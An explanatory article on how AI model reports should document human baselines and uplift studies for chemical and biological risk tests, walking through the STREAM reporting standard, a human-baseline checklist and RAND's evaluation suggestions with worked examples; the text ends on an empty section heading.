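# Proposed checklists for reporting human baselines and uplift studies in AI model reports

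## What are human baselines and uplift studies, and what must a reader know about them?

A human baseline is the score that people get, without an AI model's help, on a test also given to the model. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Developers publish the results of both in model reports (also called system cards or model cards), which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests and usually come out around the time of its release.

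Much of the safety testing looks for dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that would help someone cause serious harm. Chemical and biological (ChemBio) misuse is a standard subject. Such tests are a key part of leading developers' safety policies, their voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for ChemBio benchmarks, argues that publishing the results helps governments and outside experts avoid both too much caution and too little. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can seldom withdraw them after release. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a reporting checklist for human baselines.

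### Why a score needs a comparison

A common form of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. The score means little on its own, because a model that gets 60% might be failing an easy test or doing very well on a hard one. McCaslin and colleagues point out that nobody can judge real-world risk from such a score alone.

Readers can misjudge a model's score if they don't know how the test is graded and how well people do on it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam, the company's first open-weight model, a score of 52% on the 107 text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. That is a strong result compared with the 21.1% that experts scored on the same questions. It is also well above chance. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect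 one, so a blind guess would succeed about one time in sixteen even on the shortest questions.

It is harder to tell how strong, because Reflection AI gives the experts' score but not their number, the time they had, the resources they could use or any margin of error. On another of its tests, the model answered all 200 questions on molecular biology, while the experts answered only subsets matched to their own fields. Reflection AI discloses this, so a reader can work out which side the comparison favours. Experts probably score higher in their own fields than they would on the full test, so the model's lead (48.5% against 33% for the experts) is, if anything, too small.

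### People beside the model, and people beside other people

A human baseline is a measure of human performance that researchers compare with the model's. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who may use the model (the treatment group) with people who may not (the control group). The control group can usually still use the internet, since people without the model would have it anyway. A baseline therefore helps show whether the model performs like an expert, while an uplift study helps show whether people get further with the model than without it. Reflection AI makes the same distinction when it cautions that its virology score does not directly assess how much the model improves a user's work.

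A human baseline and an uplift study can lead to different conclusions about the same model. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices access to leading models chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Another 76 novices had only the internet. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, 5.2% of the first group and 6.6% of the second completed the core sequence of three tasks. Access to the models either did not help novices complete the sequence or helped too little for the trial to detect.

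*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested only tasks that people do at a computer, and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat the human-expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one, but the models alone often beat the novices using them. Someone who looked only at the models' scores would therefore have overestimated how well these novices performed with AI. The two studies need not contradict each other, because a correct answer can complete a task at a computer, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the work.

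*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, apply it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute reserves "uplift studies" for studies of AI's help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human participants. The word also implies improvement, although an experiment can find that AI made no difference or made people perform worse. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls the concept too poorly defined to measure easily, and recommends first specifying who might do what harm, then defining uplift on that basis. Readers of an uplift claim should first check who had help and what their results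 are being compared with.

### What a short baseline passage leaves out

Consider an invented sentence from a model report, the example passage:

> "Twelve virology PhDs with internet access averaged 41%; our model scored 60%."

The sentence gives the number of people, their field and degree, one resource they had, and their mean score. A hurried reader will conclude that the model outperforms virologists. Each of the following facts is consistent with the passage and would change that conclusion.

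| Missing detail | What might be true | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | All twelve work in one research group | 41% describes that group; virologists at large might do better or worse |
| Time allowed | They had one hour for a test that needs a day | With more time they might match the model |
| Incentives | They received a flat fee and hurried | 41% reflects low effort as well as limited knowledge |
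| Uncertainty | Individual scores ran from 15% to 75% | Twelve other virologists might have produced a quite different average |
| Resources | "Internet access" included AI chatbots | 41% is no longer a score without AI help |
| Questions answered | Each person took only questions in their own speciality | On the full test they would probably score lower, and the model's lead would grow |

Several of these faults push the human score down. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best performance of a model or of human participants. McCaslin and colleagues warn that poor elicitation of the humans produces an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Errors can also push the human score up. Hand-picking specialists in the exact topics on the test would raise the 41% and make the model look less dangerous.

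The choice of people for the baseline can even reverse the meaning of a model's score. One sample text in STREAM describes a made-up test on which science undergraduates score 60%, and a model that scores below that counts as clearly lacking expert-level skill. In the example passage, a model that scores 60% is well above people with doctorates.

The half of the sentence about the model leaves out just as much. "Our model scored 60%" could describe the average of ten runs or the best of them, with or without a search tool, and with the model's safeguards on or off. If the safeguards were on and the model refused to answer some questions, 60% understates what it can do.

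Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and judged that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to robustly support claims that a model's performance is "super-human". Developers and researchers often make such claims.

### What a short claim of uplift leaves out

Suppose a trial has 20 people in each group. Six people in the treatment group finish the task with AI, and four in the control group finish it without. The developer claims "1.5-fold uplift" in its model report.

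The tools available to the control group may matter most. If those 20 people had no internet, the figure of 1.5 includes gains that an ordinary search engine would also have given. If they had internet access and saw AI-written search summaries, or asked a chatbot at home, both groups had some AI help and the trial probably understates the effect. Keeping AI out of a control group takes a lot of work. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and on the network, let participants read online forums but not post to them, and asked everyone afterwards what they had used. Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed no conclusion. The claim of 1.5-fold uplift comes with no such information about its control group.

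Recruitment affects both the size of the result and its relevance. Developers sometimes recruit their own employees or people with a security clearance, and McCaslin and colleagues note that these people may have more technical skill or subject knowledge than the malicious users a developer worries about. Trained biologists might finish without help, which would hide a benefit to novices. A reader also needs to know how participants were assigned to groups. If volunteers chose for themselves, the more motivated ones may have picked the AI, and motivation alone could account for two extra finishers.

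Time limits and pay affect the results in less obvious ways. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the people with AI succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days sooner than those without it. If AI mostly makes people faster, a short deadline means that more people with AI finish the task than people without it, and a longer deadline might shrink that difference. Incentives matter because the people of concern would be persistent. Unpaid participants may give up early, and if those without AI give up first, the difference between the groups will be larger than it would be among determined people. Generous bonuses reduce that problem but give the control group a reason to cheat.

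A report needs to describe the treatment group as fully as the control group. Participants often get less out of AI than researchers expect. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. If the 20 people in the invented trial had no practice with the model, or if its safeguards blocked their questions, a practised user who got past the safeguards might gain far more than 1.5-fold. Training only the treatment group can inflate the result, because the lessons may teach some biology as well as how to use AI. McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups to avoid this. Hong and colleagues trained everyone before assigning the groups, so that all participants would start with a similar familiarity with AI.

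The invented 1.5-fold uplift is also uncertain because it rests on a difference of two people. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in their much larger trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If their statistical model is right, that range has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The data were therefore compatible with a modest harm, no effect, or more than a doubling. A reader who sees "1.5-fold uplift" without a range can't tell which of these remain possible.

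### Good reporting and good studies

The omissions in the two examples are faults of reporting, and they don't show whether the underlying studies were good. McCaslin and colleagues deliberately separate the quality of reporting from the quality of the study. A model report can fully meet STREAM even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it includes the details an outsider would need to find the flaws. For the same reason, they say that nobody should use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

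Hong and colleagues reported their trial fully, but it had a serious weakness. They chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, so the trial had low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. They put that probability at about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success. Because they published the expected and actual results and the power, a reader can see that the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI gives no help.

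The opposite case is a careful study reported in one sentence. Suppose the developer in the invented trial had randomly assigned people to groups, blocked all AI for the control group and paid everyone well. An outsider who saw only "1.5-fold uplift" would have to treat the trial like a careless one. In a milder example from an actual model report, cited by McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice biology benchmark as open questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation.

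*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* divides study quality into four kinds of validity and treats transparency as a separate, fifth principle. In the invented trial, construct validity concerns whether finishing the task reflects the skill that matters. Internal validity concerns whether the AI caused the increase in finishes. External validity concerns whether the result would hold for other people, tasks and models. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether 40 people are enough to support the claim. A trial could be reported with full transparency and still lack all four kinds of validity.

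Researchers do not fully agree on what a good uplift study is, either. The same guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the customary 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies and prefers a rich description of how the AI helped or failed to help, arguing that regulators are not waiting for a single yes-or-no answer. This is a reasonable argument for small, closely observed studies, but a developer who publishes a ratio is making a quantitative claim, and readers need to know how precise it is. A study that relies on description also has to report its conditions at least as fully as one that relies on numbers.

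Published recommendations focus more on disclosure than on execution. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) finds broad agreement that communication and reporting are weak points in AI evaluation, but much less frequent concern with how evaluators carry out their tests. The tests may still be unsound. Wei and colleagues fault both the execution and the reporting of human baselines, and poor reporting hides poor execution. A reviewer who had only the developer's claim about the invented trial could not tell whether the study was good or bad.

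## Who proposed the checklists, and how do they work?

Researchers published two main checklists in 2025. Wei and colleagues wrote theirs for anyone who compares people with an AI model, on any subject. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, applies only to ChemBio benchmarks but covers everything a developer should disclose about them, from the test's purpose to the conclusion about risk. RAND published a third, more tentative document that year, with suggestions for both benchmarks and uplift studies.

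### The checklist for human baselines

Wei and colleagues presented their checklist at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, in a position paper calling for more rigorous and more transparent human baselines. To work out what rigour requires, they reviewed the literature on AI testing and on measurement theory, which studies how to measure abilities that can't be observed directly and when the resulting scores are comparable.

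Wei and colleagues explain in a lay summary that they looked at how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people. Many of the same methods apply to a human baseline study, except that one of the groups is a model. For example, a developer who compares a model with twelve virologists has to ask whether they represent the whole profession, as a psychologist would with twelve volunteers.

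The resemblance is incomplete, though, because two groups of people can take the same test in the same room, whereas a model receives its questions from a program and can answer thousands of them without tiring. Vision researchers had already met this difficulty. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) offered a checklist for experiments on visual reasoning and worked through three case studies, the first of which showed how a human point of view can distort the way researchers interpret a machine's results. They wanted to find out how people and machines process what they see, while a baseline in a model report is meant to show how good the model is.

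*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance in human and machine learning comparison studies*, by Cowley and colleagues (2022), is a closer forerunner. McCaslin and colleagues draw on it in STREAM's section on baselines, citing it, for example, when they warn that a test built for models may need a new format, such as a survey page, before people can sensibly take it.

Wei and colleagues make recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline. Researchers get the most from the checklist if they read it before recruiting anyone, because some omissions cannot be fixed when writing the report. The developer in the example passage could still add a sentence on how it found its twelve virologists, but it could not report how long they spent on each question if nobody recorded the times. Readers can also use the checklist to see what a published baseline lacks.

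The checklist is mainly for researchers who run and report baselines. Wei and colleagues also have in mind the people who depend on the results, such as companies that need to know where AI fails and policymakers who worry about dangerous uses or lost jobs.

### The review of 115 baselines

Wei and colleagues then applied the checklist to 115 human baselines for foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. They found most of the comparisons not very trustworthy. Many tested too few people or effectively gave people and models different tasks.

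People's time is expensive, so researchers may give them a shortened test while the model answers every question. McCaslin and colleagues, citing the review, warn that this can make the human results less comparable with the model's. They also cite it when noting that some model reports claim a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were.

Wei and colleagues judged the 115 by a standard they wrote themselves. Someone who thinks a small sample is good enough for a rough comparison would judge some of them less harshly. The data are public, so critics can check the judgments or apply different rules. The review covers AI evaluation in general, so it is good evidence that weak baselines are common in the field, but only indirect evidence about the ChemBio tests in model reports.

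*Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025), a workshop version of the paper from earlier in the year, counted 113 baselines. The conference version counts 115 and gives more prominence to recommendations for running a baseline. Both versions reach the same conclusion.

### Who wrote STREAM, and why

STREAM has eight authors. The first, Tegan McCaslin, is independent. The others come from METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI); and Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. None lists an AI developer as an employer.

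McCaslin and colleagues note that AI model reports frequently omit basic facts about method, even though several developers say they treat AI safety as a science and often lay out their reports like scientific papers. Other fields with similar problems have benefited from common reporting rules, such as the CONSORT guidelines for clinical trials and the reproducibility checklist that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced in 2019. As warnings against relying on flawed or selective evidence of safety, McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck, which in their account obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years.

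STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote in 2024 for analysing reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each extended it independently to cover shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. They then asked for comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, choosing people with experience of transparency standards, ChemBio test design or research on misuse.

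Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, which led to clarifications in the wording. The trial was sensible because different reviewers should reach similar scores. But the paper does not report how often the five agreed, so readers can't tell how much a score depends on the scorer.

The consultation also gave developers some influence over what the standard requires. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that experts flagged as sensitive, and they tried not to add much work for teams that had already run a rigorous test. They wrote a sample answer for every criterion and found that a few sentences often suffice. They also supply a three-page fill-in-the-blank template, which may save time for teams writing reports under commercial deadlines. These choices make the standard easier to adopt, but they also mean that a full score reflects what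 developers can reasonably publish, which may be less than outsiders would like to know.

A developer could answer a question like "Does it describe how the test was developed?" with a sentence that tells the reader nothing. To prevent this, STREAM uses more specific questions, such as whether anyone checked the answer key independently.

### The 28 criteria

The 28 criteria fall into six categories, which follow a test from its purpose to the decision that rests on it.

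| Category | Number of criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and kind of misuse the test concerns, the scores that would cause concern, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards in place, and the effort made to draw out its best performance |
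| Model performance | 3 | The model's scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The people tested and their results, or the reason for having no human baseline and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have changed it, the outlook for the near future, the time for review before release, and any disagreements |

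Some of the criteria are alternatives, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28. Of the nine on construction and grading, three apply only when people grade open-ended answers and three only when a model does. Of the five on baselines, three apply to tests with a human baseline and two to tests without one. A test with a human baseline therefore has to meet 20 criteria if it is multiple-choice, and 23 if it is open-ended and graded by people.

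A developer can therefore earn full marks for baselines without testing anyone, as long as it justifies the absence and gives readers another point of comparison. It could show, for example, that a baseline would be too costly, illegal or uninformative. This is consistent with a standard for reporting.

The example passage addresses only two of the six categories, giving the model's score and a little about the people. A report with nothing more would earn no points in the other four.

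### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a list of further details for full credit. A report earns half a point for meeting the whole minimum, a full point if it also provides all or most of the further details, and nothing if it misses any part of the minimum.

One criterion is whether a report states how long the safety team (or another relevant group) had to consider the results before the model's release. A report gets no points if it states only that the team reviewed the results, half a point if it meets the minimum with a phrase like "a short period", and a full point if it gives dates or a number of days.

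Further details normally cannot make up for missing part of the minimum. Another criterion's minimum is a sample question with a sample answer, and full credit also requires a statement on whether the question is typical of the test. A report that prints a question and calls it typical but omits the answer has given two of the three items, but it still cannot earn half a point. McCaslin and colleagues describe a report that scores zero as lacking both the minimum and most of the information, so the rules don't quite settle what this report should get. A grader would presumably give it zero, since no other score is available.

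Graders score each ChemBio benchmark in a model report separately, except in the last category, where one discussion of the results can cover all the tests.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it earns a full point on every criterion that applies. They added the half point to recognise good-faith efforts and to distinguish incomplete information from none at all.

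Some requirements apply only in certain cases. For example, a report must disclose any feature of its recruitment that probably biased the sample. If a report discloses no such bias, an outsider can't tell whether there was none or the developer left it out. McCaslin and colleagues concede that such omissions may not affect the score.

The main text and the detailed appendix sometimes word a criterion differently, so graders also have to choose which version to follow. For the criterion on results under alternative testing conditions, the main text gives the full point to a developer that tried no alternatives but explains why. In the appendix, the full point depends on other disclosures, including whether the developer checked if the test's content was in the model's training data. Two careful graders could therefore give the same report different scores.

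### Everything in one document

STREAM gives credit only for information in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers tested experts and described the results in their own paper, a developer has to reproduce the details in its report, not just cite the paper, to get credit for the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want outside readers to have all the evidence in one place so that they don't overlook any of it.

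Reflection AI's report on its Beam model would lose points under this rule for giving few details about the virology experts, even if the test's designers had published the rest.

Developers sometimes alter a public test or use only some of its questions, so the experts' score on the original may not be comparable with the model's score. Under the rule, developers have to describe both sides of the comparison in their own reports, which makes readers more likely to notice a mismatch than if they had to look up the benchmark paper themselves.

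A developer that ran the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools, only needs to name the software it used if that software is open source. The developer can also describe its threat models and its usual way of prompting once for the whole report, as long as readers can tell which tests they apply to.

### What developers may withhold

Some details of a dangerous-capability test could help a malicious reader, and others are trade secrets. If a sample question is sensitive, the developer can redact much of it, as long as the rest still shows how complex the task is.

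For other details, developers can use attestation. The developer leaves the information out of the public report, gives it to an independent party, such as a government's AI security institute, and confirms in the report that it has done so. The independent party then provides a statement about what it received. A developer that follows these steps loses no points. McCaslin and colleagues identify criteria that are likely to need attestation, such as those on bypassing a model's safeguards. They also allow it for other criteria if the developer reasonably believes that publication would be against the public interest.

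When a developer could prove the rigour of its elicitation only by revealing sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for an independent party to attest that it examined the developer's methods and found them thorough. This tells readers more than a confirmation that the party received a file, which shows only that someone outside the company holds the information.

### The gap for uplift studies

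Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of its criteria to matter also for uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. They caution that the criteria are not sufficient for either method and that some may need adapting. They think the standard would be fairly simple to extend to benchmarks on other subjects, such as cybersecurity.

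The omission of uplift studies is serious because they can matter more than benchmarks in a decision about risk. McCaslin and colleagues note that models are approaching the top scores on many benchmarks, while uplift studies can be harder and closer to the real risk. In one of STREAM's sample texts, a fictional developer cites an uplift study with novices as the primary evidence for its conclusion and a multiple-choice biology benchmark as supporting evidence. A real developer with the same evidence could earn full marks for how it reports its benchmarks while describing the uplift study in a few lines.

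STREAM has an appendix of preliminary guidance on reporting uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed several people who had run such studies and grouped their advice under four subjects: task design, choice of participants, treatment and control groups, and participants' skill with AI. They make provisional recommendations about what to report on each subject, such as how the developer recruited participants and what it did to make them follow the study's rules. The appendix has no minimum or full-credit levels, so graders cannot use it to score an uplift study.

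The appendix also points developers to established rules in other fields. CONSORT covers the reporting of clinical trials, and SPIRIT covers their written plans. ICH E9, a guideline for trials that support drug approval, deals with statistical problems such as missing data. The American Economic Association runs a registry where researchers can record their plans in advance.

Rules borrowed from drug trials only partly suit AI trials, because a control group can easily use AI at home, a problem drug trials seldom face. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has since offered guidance specifically for AI trials.

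### RAND's suggestions

RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, by Paskov, Byun, Wei and Webster, on 1 May 2025, about three months before STREAM appeared. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, the European Union's term for models that can do many kinds of task. The document collects practices that may make an evaluation's conclusions sounder, help them hold outside the test, and allow other researchers to reproduce the results. It has suggestions for uplift studies, benchmarks and evaluations of any type.

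RAND arranges the suggestions by the four stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Most of the document is therefore about how to carry out a test. McCaslin and colleagues say the suggestions relevant to reporting include registering the analysis in advance, specifying how the evaluators prompted the model and how much computing power they allowed it, and giving baseline scores for comparison.

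McCaslin and colleagues also take their definition of an uplift study from this work. The definition specifies a comparison with the tools people already have, such as internet search, so a study whose control group had no tools would not measure uplift in this sense.

The EU's AI Act sets evaluation requirements for providers of general-purpose models that present systemic risk, and RAND offers these providers ideas for doing the evaluations rigorously. RAND also writes for outside evaluators, academic researchers and policymakers who have to judge whether an evaluation was rigorous.

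McCaslin and colleagues considered RAND's suggestions and the human-baseline checklist by Wei and colleagues before they wrote STREAM. They concluded that each addressed particular gaps, but that no existing proposal covered the whole evaluation in a form developers could easily use in a model report. A developer could reasonably use all three, with RAND's suggestions for planning, the checklist for testing people, and STREAM for writing up the evaluation.

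Paskov, Byun and Wei worked on both the RAND document and the human-baseline checklist. McCaslin and colleagues cite both and thank Paskov and Wei for their feedback. Where the three documents agree on what a report should contain, their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

### Later versions

McCaslin and colleagues called their standard version 1 because they expected to revise it as the science of evaluation matured. In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* still used version 1 to assess three model reports. In January 2026, GovAI's page for the standard mentioned no later version. RAND's February 2026 listing of Wei and colleagues' conference paper still gives the figure of 115 baselines.

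## What should a report say about the people tested?

A baseline score measures the performance of the people tested, so STREAM's first criterion on human baselines, 5(i-a), covers who they were and how the developer found them. To meet the minimum, a report must state the number of participants and their qualifications. If the report calls them experts, it must name their fields and give either their education or their relevant professional experience. For anyone else, it must state what kind of people they are (novices, for example) and give some background relevant to the task.

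For full credit, the report must also briefly describe how the developer recruited the participants and disclose anything about the recruitment that probably biased the sample. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of experts who all come from one research group.

They also wrote a sample text as a model of good reporting. In it, a fictional developer tests 15 people with doctorates: six in microbiology, four in synthetic biology, three in biochemistry and two in virology. They have between 4 and 28 years of experience. The developer found them through an existing network of experts, through referrals from the first participants and by writing to researchers who had recently published. It also discloses that 13 of the 15 are based in the United States.

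A reader can tell from those sentences that if the test were mostly about virology, only two of the 15 would be answering questions in their own field. Referrals often bring in people who trained or worked together, so the group may also be less varied than 15 strangers would be.

### Why "expert" needs a definition

Evaluators often treat expert-level performance as the mark of a highly capable model, so the choice of experts affects the score at which a developer starts to worry. McCaslin and colleagues warn that "expert" is open to interpretation and can include people whose expertise has little relevance to the threat.

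On a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, a technician without a degree who has grown cells every day for ten years is an expert. A virologist with a doctorate and 20 years of experience is close to a novice if they have only compared viral genomes on a computer. If a developer fills its "expert" group with virologists who have never grown cells in a dish, the baseline will be low and the model will seem to have passed expert level when it may not have.

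Even people in roughly the right field can score differently from one speciality to another. In another of STREAM's sample texts, the fictional experts average 62% on the whole test, but the microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions in their main speciality and 58.3% on questions in a different area. A model that scored 65% in both areas would be below the microbiologists' average in the first and above it in the second.

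The minimum requirement only partly solves this problem. "Virology PhD" gives a field and a level of education, but it fits the genome analyst as well as someone who works at a laboratory bench. The sample text about the 15 experts is more helpful because it also states how many had worked in high-containment laboratories. A developer that wants readers to trust the word "expert" should describe the participants' experience with the kind of work being tested, even though the criterion does not require this.

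### The population behind the sample

A developer that tests twelve virologists and then reports "Our model outperforms virologists" is making a claim about virologists in general. Under criterion 5(i-a), the report describes the twelve and any likely bias in choosing them, but it does not have to state which larger population they represent.

Wei and colleagues also address decisions that researchers make before writing the report, and McCaslin and colleagues cite them on two of these. Researchers should ideally use a power calculation to decide how many people to test, because small samples give noisy estimates. They should also account for selection bias when planning recruitment, since a recruitment method can favour some kinds of people over others.

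STREAM requires neither step for credit. A developer that tested twelve people because only twelve responded gets the same credit as one that calculated the number in advance. STREAM does add a penalty for vagueness, giving no credit on this criterion to a report that calls its participants experts without naming their field.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has more detailed recommendations on population and screening. They are for uplift trials, but most would suit a baseline too. Researchers should define the target population separately from the people they tested, justify the choice, and report how closely the two match. They should set eligibility rules in advance, and these may include a knowledge test or a language check. They should define who counts as screened, enrolled, completed and analysed, and report every exclusion with its reason.

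Criterion 5(i-a) does not cover exclusions, although they can change a baseline considerably. Suppose the developer in the example passage actually tested 20 virologists and dropped eight for lack of effort. If those eight averaged 20%, the exclusions raised the human average from 32.6% to 41%. It would be sensible to drop people who clicked through the test in five minutes, but dropping people who tried and did badly would make virologists look better than they are and the model look less impressive. Readers can judge the exclusions only if the report gives their number and the reasons for them. Preferably, it would also give both averages.

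Reporting the extra detail takes more work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines and acknowledges that some teams will find them demanding. Nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. STREAM's shorter list is more realistic for a model report written in a hurry, but adding a sentence on the target population and another on exclusions would take little effort.

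### Grading the example passage

The example passage describes its participants as "twelve virology PhDs". This gives their number, field and education, which meets the minimum for criterion 5(i-a). The passage earns half a point because it includes nothing about recruitment.

Small changes in wording would change the grade:

| Description of the participants | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Virology PhDs" | 0 | The number is missing |
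| "Twelve experts, recruited through a professional society" | 0 | The field and the education or experience are missing, and the detail on recruitment cannot replace them |
| "Twelve virology PhDs" | 0.5 | The minimum is complete, but recruitment is missing |
| "Twelve virology PhDs, recruited by email from one research group, where all of them work" | 1 | The report describes the recruitment and discloses the likely bias |

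The last version gets full credit for a poor sample, because a reader can now discount any claim about virologists in general.

### Who counts as a novice in an uplift study

Uplift studies often test whether AI could help people with little training, so the definition of "novice" matters as much as the definition of "expert" for a baseline. In STREAM's appendix on uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state what characteristics they wanted in participants and, if they wanted novices, how they decided who counted as one.

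One of STREAM's sample texts defines novice-level experience as no more than an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This definition is clear, but it includes both a microbiology graduate who spent a year in a laboratory and a mathematics graduate who has never worked in one, even though AI might help one much more than the other.

A report should describe participants' previous experience with chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend reporting demographics such as age and education. Several practitioners they interviewed found it useful to collect data on experience with AI and on cognitive or behavioural traits, using tests or questionnaires. With this information, researchers can check whether differences between participants, rather than access to AI, explain the result.

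*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording such data for each individual. In the invented trial from the first section, six of the 20 people with AI finished the task. If five of those six had worked in a laboratory before, we would learn little about novices from the trial. Readers could not tell this from a report that stated only that "15% of participants had laboratory experience", even though the figure would be accurate.

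Mixing levels of experience causes a similar difficulty. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 study for which OpenAI recruited 50 experts and 50 students. A single average over all 100 would describe neither group well.

A report should describe participants' experience with AI separately from their subject expertise, because a novice in biology may be highly skilled with chatbots. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and rated each methodological problem by how far it stems from the nature of language models. They class recruitment as a familiar problem that standard methods can still largely handle, but consider differences in AI skill harder because the standard remedies are inadequate. People's skill also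 changes as the technology spreads, so "regular AI users" recruited in 2024 may not resemble those recruited in 2026.

A report should say when the study took place and how the researchers measured participants' skill with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring this skill before assigning people to groups. By the end of a trial, the treatment group will have had more practice with AI, so a questionnaire given then could no longer show how skilled they were at the start.

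### Employees, colleagues and people with clearance

Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 uplift studies, six of them mainly about biology. The researchers had relied mainly on convenience samples, recruiting whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Recruiting more people this way makes an estimate more precise without making the sample representative.

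A study that tests the company's own employees may overstate the uplift, because people who use the company's models every day may get more out of AI than an outsider would. If the study instead tests people with a security clearance, it could understate the uplift to novices, because those people may already know the subject well.

McCaslin and colleagues note that participants who know each other may help one another when the study is meant to measure individual performance. If someone in the control group gets advice from a colleague who has the AI model, that person has received AI help indirectly, and the measured difference between the groups shrinks. A report on such a sample should state how many participants were colleagues or friends and what the researchers did to keep them from sharing answers.

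McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who use convenience samples to explore how the sample may have affected the results, but do not tell them to avoid such samples. In a study of employees, that could mean comparing those who use AI heavily at work with those who rarely do. If the heavy users gained far more, outsiders with less practice would probably gain less than the study's average.

### Substitutes for people nobody can recruit

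A developer concerned about terrorists cannot recruit them for a trial, so researchers must make assumptions about which characteristics matter most and try to match those, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. The substitutes are often students. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will use college students, who are likely to be highly motivated and to know something about AI already.

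A report can make the substitution open to criticism by comparing the participants with the people described in its threat model, one characteristic at a time. The developer of the invented trial might write:

> "Our threat model concerns people without biological training who are willing to work for months. We recruited 40 students through posters at one university. None had studied biology since school or worked in a laboratory. We consider this a close match on knowledge. Most used AI chatbots every week, which may be more often than the people we are concerned about do. We could not match those people's persistence, and the trial lasted only two weeks."

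An outside expert could now object to a particular assumption. For example, the expert might argue that the people of concern use AI just as often as students do, or that persistence matters so much that a two-week trial with students reveals very little. If the report had described the participants only as "novices", the expert would have had nothing specific to dispute.

Readers cannot tell from the comparison how far to adjust the result. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that uplift may depend on many characteristics of the user and that researchers do not yet fully understand how. A developer therefore has no reliable way to estimate the gain among terrorists from a gain among students. The safest course is to limit the claim to the kind of people tested.

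*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a sentence template that starts with the population and the task, gives the estimated effect of access to AI, and ends by stating that wider conclusions need additional evidence. Using this template, the developer of the invented trial would have to begin with "Among 40 students at one university", which makes it harder to go straight from 1.5-fold uplift to a statement about malicious users.

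### How much to disclose about individuals

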